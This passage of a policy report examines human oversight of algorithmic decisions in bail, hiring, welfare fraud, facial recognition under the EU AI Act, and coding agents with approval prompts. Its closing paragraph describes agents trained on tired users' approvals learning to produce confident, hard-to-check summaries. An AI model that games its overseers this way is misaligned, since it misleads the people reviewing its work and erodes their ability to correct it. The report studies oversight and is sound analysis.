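In the United States, a judge often decides soon after an arrest whether the person goes home or stays in jail until trial. Many courts give the judge a computer's estimate of the risk that the person will miss a court date or face a new arrest. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges went against the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. They refused to release 12% of the people it would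 have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A judge might depart from the tool only because she is more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with those for the 80% whom the tool rated least risky.

This required estimating how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Their cases show roughly how all defendants below that score would behave, including those detained by stricter judges. The researchers then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everybody.

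On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10% did better than the tool. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and had similar politics, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they paid attention to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The judges who did worse gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, detaining more low-risk people.

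Angelova and colleagues can estimate what share of judges beat the tool much more reliably than they can identify those judges, because even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, chance still affects each judge's results. This makes it hard to let only the best judges overrule the tool and require the rest to follow it. The same policy would be harder to apply to recruiters, since most employers have far less data on each one.

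Another bail study had contrasting results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge saw a tool's recommendation. Seeing it raised the judge's rate of agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points but didn't measurably reduce mistakes. Following the tool in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who wouldn't have committed a new offence. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

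The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the tool ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges do and still recommend bail far too often. If so, the court should change the threshold rather than ask judges to correct it one case at a time. Where to set the threshold depends on how much risk the court will accept to keep fewer people in jail.

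Recommendations also affect who gets the blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges get less blame for a release that goes badly if they followed the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) similarly model a recommendation as a default that decision-makers have an incentive to follow. If these explanations are right, teaching reviewers to recognise errors won't be enough, because agreeing with the recommendation will still be safer for them.

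### Biased advice on hiring and lending

Article 14 is also supposed to protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether overseers provide that protection. In its experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received no AI advice, while others received advice from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

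The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, according to the summary in EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The JRC concluded that their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased against one gender, though the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews and workshops, the JRC found that people tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

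If overseers also can't distinguish a discriminatory recommendation from a fair one in individual cases, they will override both at the same rate. Then d equals f in the break-even formula, and oversight reduces errors only when more than half of the recommendations are wrong, an error rate at which no employer should be using the system.

A recruiter who sees only one woman's application can't tell whether the program would have ranked a man with the same qualifications higher. Someone with access to thousands of rankings can test this by changing the name on each application and rerunning the program. The JRC's results therefore favour fixing the system before anyone uses it and checking its rankings for patterns of bias afterwards. They are weaker evidence about errors that one application can reveal, such as a misread diploma. Real recruiters might also be more careful than participants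 in an experiment, who don't risk a lawsuit.

### When review was missing or empty

Michigan's unemployment agency is a rare case where decisions made with and without staff can be compared. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers reported. The system sent claimants a questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't answer in time, even if they had never seen the questionnaire. The state could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

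The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. About 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings the computer made alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played some part.

The agency did not assign cases at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence for human review than it looks. Staff may have handled cases in which the claimant had replied or the evidence was clearer from the start, so we can't attribute the whole difference of 41 percentage points to their review. Even if staff removed half of the system's errors, the agency still wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people with staff involved.

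Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. It compared the income they had reported with tax records. The tax records gave annual income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the rest of the year. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had earned nothing, so they would appear to have hidden A$13,000.

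The EDPS recounts that employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for volume. More time would have helped only employees who were allowed to question the method, because the sums themselves were correct. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

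Employers can take away a reviewer's authority without changing the software, as some Polish job centres did. From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from their superiors. Such a ban would be hard to defend under Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires overseers to have the necessary authority.

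However, the Act might not cover any of these three systems. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. MiDAS and Robodebt mostly applied such rules. If a welfare agency used a trained model to decide who must repay benefits, the system would fall under Annex III and need human oversight, but a crude formula used for the same decision could be exempt even if it made more mistakes.

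### Green's objection and his alternative

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that legally requiring a human reviewer may itself do harm. It surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

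Green first argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He cites automation bias and studies in which US judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help, and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. He acknowledges the Allegheny study as evidence against this view.

Green's second complaint, a political one, is that when everyone believes a reviewer will catch the mistakes, an agency can buy a tool it would otherwise have to reject. When the tool then harms someone, the agency can blame the reviewer, who becomes a "moral crumple zone". Green quotes Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

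Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it changes no decisions, and that if it does change some, the court's doubts about its accuracy and fairness apply in full.

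Green doesn't want agencies to remove reviewers and let the software decide. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to publish a written case for it, which the public or an elected body would then have to approve. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the role of the algorithm would depend on how far the tool deserves trust and how much the decision calls for individual judgement:

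| | Little individual judgement needed | Much individual judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy tool | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency wanted people and software to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who will do the job. It would also have to keep monitoring the results after launch, including whether overrides differ by race.

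Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to this in EU law. It requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe their oversight measures. But they don't have to show that those measures work, and no outside body has to approve the assessment.

### How good is the alternative?

Green is right to demand evidence, because an agency can't predict from general principles how well human review will work. The studies above strengthen his case, since their results differ. Reviewers caught many errors in Allegheny but failed to stop discrimination in the JRC's experiment. In the larger bail study, about 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, but the judge in Dane County did better than the tool alone.

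Green's starting point is less convincing. When evidence is lacking, he usually wants people to decide without the tool. But most agencies have never tested their unaided staff either, and if the bail tool ranks defendants better than nine judges in ten, withholding it until the research is finished also harms people. It would be fairer to require the same evidence for the existing practice as for the new one. Laboratory tests may also mislead, since a volunteer deciding about an imaginary family doesn't behave like a hotline worker deciding about a real child.

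A different reply accepts that overseers are unreliable and tries to design institutions that allow for this. The legal scholar Johann Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust", borrowing from the way democracies limit officials' power without expecting them to be perfect. The EDPS describes six principles he proposed in 2023. An organisation should justify its use of the system, rotate the people who oversee it, have several people share decisions, and give each overseer a narrow mandate. Those affected should be able to go to court, and the organisation should publish how its oversight works, including any test results.

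These measures would have made Robodebt harder to sustain, because the government would have had to defend the averaging in a published justification. They would do less about the problem in the hiring experiment, because rotating recruiters or asking three instead of one doesn't help much if all of them put the company's interests first, as the EDPS itself points out. Laux doesn't claim that his principles would eliminate the risks of AI.

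The EDPS's position is close to Green's. It accepts that human oversight can't make up for a defective system, wants bans on systems that violate fundamental rights, and suggests public evaluation and approval before use. But it puts more faith than Green does in improving the reviewer's job, by giving reviewers enough time, training them on examples of failure, and protecting them from reprisals when they override the system. It also calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight performs. Without these, a regulator would struggle to tell whether an office had followed this advice or only put it in writing.

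### Why accuracy doesn't settle the matter

The break-even formula requires a correct answer to compare each decision with. For a mammogram, that answer is whether the woman has cancer, but for many decisions about people it depends partly on the decision's purpose.

Bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied is an unusually clear case because judges there must by law consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. At sentencing, a judge may also weigh punishment and the chance of reform, so two reasonable judges can disagree without either making a factual mistake. Recruiters have the same difficulty, since one hospital may want the nurse with the best exam results and another the one most likely to stay for ten years.

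Even an accurate prediction may be about the wrong outcome. The Allegheny tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home, which is the county's own decision. If the county had been removing too many children from poor families, a highly accurate tool would learn to predict that the county would keep doing so.

People also have a claim to a hearing, to reasons and to someone accountable for the result, however often the decision-maker is right. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, connect human oversight to fairness partly on these grounds. To illustrate empathy, they describe a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has a learning disability or looks after younger siblings. An algorithm that had only the student's marks would treat the student as weak or lazy.

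A hearing can therefore also improve accuracy by bringing out unrecorded facts. The best bail judges paid attention to similar facts, such as mental illness and poverty. But having a human decide doesn't guarantee that the person will be heard. In that city, judges usually decided before the hearing began, announced the result by video link in less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions.

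Giving reasons for a decision also requires more than having a person sign it. A caseworker who agrees with a score because it is high can only repeat the score when the family asks why. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by many Annex III decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and someone has to have understood the case to give that explanation properly.

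Accountability is a weaker argument for reviewing every output. Corrêa and colleagues note that an AI system has no legal personality, so a person has to be liable for what it does. But the company that built it and the agency that uses it are already legal persons, and a court can order either to pay compensation. Naming the official who chose the system would put responsibility on someone with real control over it, which most reviewers lack.

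Green objects to meeting these claims by letting the system decide and giving people a right to complain, because this puts the burden on those already harmed, many of whom don't know how to complain or can't wait for a remedy. In Michigan, people could lose their tax refund before they knew that anyone suspected them. Checking a random sample of decisions, as Utah does with prescriptions, has a similar weakness. It may reveal that the system is failing, but it doesn't help people whose cases weren't in the sample.

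It seems reasonable for the timing of human review to depend on what is at stake. If an agency wants to take someone's money, child or freedom, a person should hear them first, even if hearings don't make decisions more accurate on average. When less is at stake, as when someone is refused a library card, the hearing can wait until an appeal.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

EU law has protected some of these claims since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 covers simple formulas as well as AI, so a European version of Robodebt could fall under it.

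Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation can add an employee who clicks "approve" and argue that a human made the decision. Data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole with guidance, which Green quotes, requiring oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

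In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a woman in Germany who was refused a loan and asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. If the Court had accepted this argument, neither company might have had to answer to her, because the lender hadn't calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

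The same reasoning could apply to the program that ranks job applicants. Suppose 300 nurses apply and the hospital's recruiters read only the top 30 applications. However carefully they read those, the other 270 applicants are rejected on the ranking alone. The software firm could then have duties under Article 22, even though the hospital chose the cut-off and the firm may not know about it. Having someone glance at a list of the 270 names would probably not change that.

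It is harder to tell when a reviewer who does read the cases relies too much on the score. According to an audit mentioned by the EDPS, Spanish police officers kept to the assessment of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the officers had stopped thinking or the system was usually right. Some regulators treat constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives reviewers a reason to occasionally overrule correct scores to show that they are using their own judgment.

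A better test would look at what reviewers do when the score is wrong, as the Allegheny study did. Without waiting for a fault, an agency could ask caseworkers to record their own assessment of some cases before they see the score, then check how often they abandon an assessment that later proves right. For decisions with no agreed right answer, it could at least ask the caseworker to explain the result to the person concerned without mentioning the score.

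## Facial recognition: the rule that two people must confirm a match

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers for one kind of AI system. Under Article 14(5), an organisation that uses remote biometric identification may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

### Which matches need two people

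Remote biometric identification means working out who somebody is by comparing their face or another bodily feature with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* separates this from verification, which only checks a claimed identity. The two-person rule applies to a search that compares a still from a bank's security camera with millions of stored photographs, but not to an airport gate, which only verifies that a traveller matches the passport they have just scanned.

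With some exceptions, the Act bars police from identifying people in public places in real time, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. The Act classes later searches of recorded images as high-risk but allows them.

According to Recital 73, one of the two people may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record both checks. Neither person has to write down reasons.

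The two reviewers can block a match but can't create one. If they reject a correct match, the police lose a lead, but an innocent person may go to jail if they confirm a false one. This is one of the settings where a deployer should want people to be able to override the system in one direction only.

### The exception for police and borders

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exemption must come from a law, so a police force can't exempt itself. But the European Commission's consolidated text gives no test of what is disproportionate, so a country could try to exempt all police searches.

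Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reports that negotiators widened the exemption from this "four-eye principle" while the Act was still a draft. When member states agreed on the final details, some legal experts warned that gaps in the rules on biometric identification could harm human rights, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*.

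The objection to this exception is that it can require fewer checks where a mistake would do far more harm. If a supermarket uses facial recognition to spot known shoplifters, assuming data protection law allows it, two people must confirm a match before a guard asks anyone to leave. If police in an exempt country want to arrest the same person, confirmation by one officer may be enough.

There is a reasonable argument for some exception. At night, a police station may have only one officer available to check a match with an armed suspect. That would justify acting on one check and getting the second as soon as possible. But the exception is broad enough to also cover a fraud investigation that lasts for weeks, where this argument doesn't apply.

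Exempt police forces would still have to follow other articles of the Act, which forbid decisions with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the system's output. That word creates the same loophole for token human checks as it does in Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Why "separately" matters

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and the system produces 1,000 of them:

| Arrangement | False matches that get through |
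|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 (20%) |
| Two reviewers who work separately | 40 (4%) |
| The second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and agrees with 80% of the wrong confirmations | 160 (16%) |

The deployer pays for two reviewers in each of the last two rows, but the second reviewer catches 160 mistakes in one row and only 40 in the other.

Even 4% is optimistic, because it assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Some pairs of photographs mislead most people. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), 30 people tried out the test, and their average accuracy ranged from 97% on the easiest pair to 23% on the hardest. Suppose half of the false matches are close lookalikes, which each reviewer confirms 35% of the time, and the other half are easier, which each confirms 5% of the time. Each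 reviewer would still confirm 20% of false matches on average, but two reviewers working separately would both confirm about 6%.

The reviewers also depend on the same photograph as the software. If it is blurred, the second reviewer is missing the same details as the first reviewer and the software.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

The 20% in this example is realistic. People recognise their friends easily, even in bad photographs, but unfamiliar faces are much harder. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports error rates of up to 20% even when the photographs are high-quality, evenly lit and similar in pose.

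Professionals are often no better. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 30 Australian passport officers compared people standing at their desks with photographs. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the valid ones. The test was easy in some respects, because the photographs were only days old and the "impostors" came from a small group of students. More experienced officers were no more accurate, perhaps because officers rarely find out when they are wrong.

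Searching a database makes the task harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar to a target. People then had to pick out the target or decide that it was not among them. Passport staff who used this kind of software at work were right 48.1% of the time, about the same as untrained people (47.6%). Seven specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time.

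These scores may be lower than for a typical police search, because the photographs were often taken years apart and many showed children or teenagers. But police images are usually worse than passport photographs. The software also picks out the innocent people who look most like the target, and a larger database contains closer lookalikes.

### When the computer has already given an answer

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how an earlier verdict affects a reviewer. They gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each label was correct half the time.

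| What volunteers were told | Different people wrongly called the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much similarity volunteers wanted to see before they answered "same", but didn't make them worse at telling faces apart. A human's verdict had as much influence as a computer's, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people than computers. Hiding the software's score from the second reviewer is therefore not enough if that reviewer can still see the first one's decision.

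The effect was much smaller than in the invented example. On these figures, if the second reviewer saw the first one's mistaken "same", the share of false matches that pass both reviewers would rise from 3.6% to about 4.8%. But the volunteers had no reason to please whoever supplied the label. A junior officer who checks a superior's work may agree far more often.

Irrelevant facts about a suspect can also influence whom people identify. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a picture of a robber and three supposed matches, none of whom was the robber. One match, chosen at random, was described as having a record of similar crimes. Of the participants who picked anyone, 51% picked that man, while 26% and 23% picked the other two. In a second task, random "confidence scores" affected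 how similar the faces seemed but not whom people picked. Most participants wrongly identified someone in both tasks.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people the verdicts of a simulated system and told them truthfully that it was right 92.3% of the time. The participants were right 65.3% of the time before seeing its answer and 78.9% afterwards, so they must have rejected at least 14% of its correct answers. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer made them less accurate.

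In most police searches, wrongly accepting a match is a more serious mistake than wrongly rejecting one. A reviewer who sees hundreds of correct matches can stop expecting a false one. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. At the higher rate, two reviewers working separately would both miss about a quarter of the false matches.

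### Two reviewers or better reviewers?

Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. Individuals were right 81.8% of the time in the first round. Averaging the answers of two different people raised accuracy to 84.9%, and averaging three raised it to 88.5%. Averaging one person's own answers helped less (82.8% for two and 84.0% for three), which supports the Act's requirement that different people confirm a match.

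But the Act requires both reviewers to confirm a match, so their judgments aren't averaged. In the first round, people confirmed 85% of the true matches and 21% of the false ones. If two such people made independent mistakes, both would confirm 72% of the true matches and 4.5% of the false ones. The second reviewer therefore prevents many wrongful identifications, but the police also lose some correct ones.

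Reviewers may also need short shifts. Over the three rounds, lasting about 23 minutes in total, the share of false matches that people confirmed rose from 21% to over 30%. When another group did the rounds a week apart, the share rose only from 23% to 25%.

A deployer could also choose skilled reviewers. Some of the passport officers scored 100% and others below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. A single reviewer who wrongly confirmed only 5% of false matches would do almost as well as two average ones working separately. However, *Improving face identification with specialist teams* found that selecting people by their scores on standard face tests brought only modest gains on a realistic task. Pooling the team's decisions improved accuracy further, so a deployer should both select skilled reviewers and pool their decisions.

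Trained forensic examiners seem a safer choice of second reviewer than the "super-recognisers" whom some police forces employ for their unusual talent with faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that super-recognisers are fast and confident but lean towards saying "same person". Examiners are about as accurate, but they decide more slowly and don't have that bias. The difference matters because the second reviewer is there to stop false matches.

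### Arrests after a false match

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count doesn't give an error rate. It is also probably incomplete, because people may never learn that software identified them.

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used facial recognition to link her to a bank fraud. She denied ever visiting North Dakota, and bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the crime. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that she spent six months in jail before the authorities dropped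 the charges.

Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as enough for an arrest without corroborating evidence, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). Fargo's police chief at the time admitted in March 2026 that there had been errors in the investigation. *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (Electric 94.9, 2026) reports that the city has asked the judge to dismiss the case.

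A court in Kentucky has let a similar case proceed. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy treated facial recognition only as a source of leads, but the detective relied on the match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the US constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling doesn't establish that the detective did what Osorio alleges.

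An older case from Detroit did include a check by a second person. Software matched a still from a shop's security video to Robert Williams's old driving licence photograph. A detective put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. But the contractor had seen the thief only in the same video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based only on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

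Two careful reviewers might not have prevented these arrests, because an innocent person can look very much like the suspect. If one adult in a million resembled the suspect closely enough to convince both reviewers, a database of 10 million adult faces would contain about ten such people. Comparing photographs wouldn't reveal which of them, if any, committed the crime. Police need evidence from another source, such as the bank records that placed Lipps in Tennessee. Article 14(5) doesn't explicitly require reviewers to look for such evidence. The Kentucky ruling is stricter on this point because it requires corroboration beyond another look at the face.

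### What the draft standard would add

The draft European standard on human oversight devotes clause 5.8 to remote biometric identification. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from Germany's standards body, lists five parts in its table of contents. The experiments suggest what each should require:

| Part of clause 5.8 | A requirement that would fit the evidence |
|---|---|
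| Technical prevention of unreviewed outputs | The system releases no identification until it has recorded two confirmations |
| Review process and interface | Reviewers see the faces in random order, without scores or criminal records |
| Independence of reviewers | Nobody sees the other reviewer's verdict before recording their own |
| Documentation | The log keeps each reviewer's first answer, even if they later change it |
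| Competency of reviewers | Reviewers pass a face-matching test, whatever their years of service |

The first part could matter most in practice. Osorio's complaint describes a policy that existed only on paper, which a busy detective can ignore. It is much harder to ignore software that withholds the name until two people have logged in and confirmed the match.

A competency requirement would also change a lot. A 2023 US government audit, which Stewart and Kukucka cite, found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed training in it. But a training certificate would be weak evidence of competence, since face-matching courses produce little or no improvement.

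Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people who can't have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it happened. If a reviewer confirms one of them, the deployer knows the reviewer was wrong. Over many searches, this would show how often each reviewer confirms false matches and whether two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

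## Software agents that ask for approval

A software agent carries out a whole task, whereas the AI systems used by courts, clinics and police forces mostly give a person one result to check, such as a score or a match. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans and acts by itself to reach a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. This definition excludes a program that only completes the line of code a developer is typing.

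Suppose a hospital uses an agent to hire nurses. A recruiter asks it to find and invite the best candidates for a ward. The agent then searches job sites, reads applications, ranks the applicants and writes to them, although nobody has programmed the individual steps.

An agent that uses approval prompts shows the user what it is about to do and waits for the user to approve or refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally did this by default before running a command or changing a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

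### Where a mistake becomes permanent

If 300 nurses apply, the task might go like this:

| What the agent does | Can a person still undo it? |
|---|---|
| Searches job sites for more candidates | Yes, if somebody notices who is missing |
| Ranks the applicants and picks 30 | Yes, because nobody outside the hospital has seen the ranking |
| Drafts 30 invitations and 270 rejections | Yes, by editing or deleting them |
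| Sends the messages | No. The hospital can apologise, but a rejected nurse may have taken another job |
| Books the interviews | Mostly, with some inconvenience |
| Deletes the rejected applications | Only if the hospital has a backup |

The last easy chance to correct a bad ranking comes just before the agent sends the messages. But an approval prompt that reads only "Send 270 messages?" won't help much, because a polite rejection looks the same whether or not the nurse deserved it. Prompts also cover only what the agent does, so the reviewer won't learn from them about a good candidate whom the search missed.

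Royce Priem, commenting on the European Commission forum post *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), argues that Article 14(4)(d) and (e) assume there is still time to intervene. If so, deployers would need to record whether an action was still reversible when the overseer acted. This is only one commenter's reading, but an override can do little for the applicants once the messages have been sent.

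### What the draft guidelines say about agents

Parts of this agent would be exempt from the high-risk rules if the hospital bought them separately. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists tools that find, rank or score candidates as high-risk, and tools that only schedule interviews or acknowledge applications as exempt. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's blog article, interprets the list of exemptions as exhaustive, so a provider can't claim an exemption for any other reason.

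A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting up the agent either. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system, explicitly including agents that work through linked actions. The scheduler could stay exempt only if it were genuinely separable and did not feed into the selection.

A company that sells a general office agent also cannot rely on terms of service that forbid high-risk uses. If its advertising promotes the agent for hiring, the European Commission would still count hiring as an intended purpose.

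The draft doesn't specify how many of an agent's actions a person must approve. Most coding agents fall outside Article 14 because writing ordinary software isn't an Annex III use, but people have more experience overseeing them than any other kind of agent.

### How developers check coding agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All used agents at work at least weekly, and most had programmed for seven years or more.

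The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed files it must never delete, agreed a plan with it, and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed its code, which they found harder than reviewing their own. Each time the agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to check everything again, in case it had changed something else.

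One developer read and approved every line. Others relied on four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

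Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for relying on tests, at least when a person has checked that they test the right things. Recruiters would be worse off, because they could approve a plan to "rank by experience" without learning that the agent counts parental leave against applicants, and no test can show that the best nurses are on the shortlist.

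Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The study relied on interviews, and what the developers said they do may differ from what they do. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them work.

### Approval fatigue

People who see repeated approval prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic initially reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

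A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, since most commands are harmless. Users' settings are better evidence. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

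Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default in its product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline over a session may reflect differences between testers. The experiment measured only how often people and the check caught dangerous commands (d in the break-even formula), not how often they refused harmless ones (f). Still, real users would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the automated check.

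Article 14(1) still requires a human overseer, but an automated check can reduce the number of decisions left to that person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes people's ability to do it, as well as tiring them. Agents can make mistakes that don't show in the final output, so somebody has to follow the work as it happens. That takes expertise and sustained attention, and people who delegate their work for long periods lose practice in both. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's warning about plant operators' fading skills.

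They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use approvals to train and evaluate their agents. If tired users approve summaries that sound confident and are easy to skim, and the company counts those approvals as successes, its next agent may produce more summaries like these, which are even harder to check properly.

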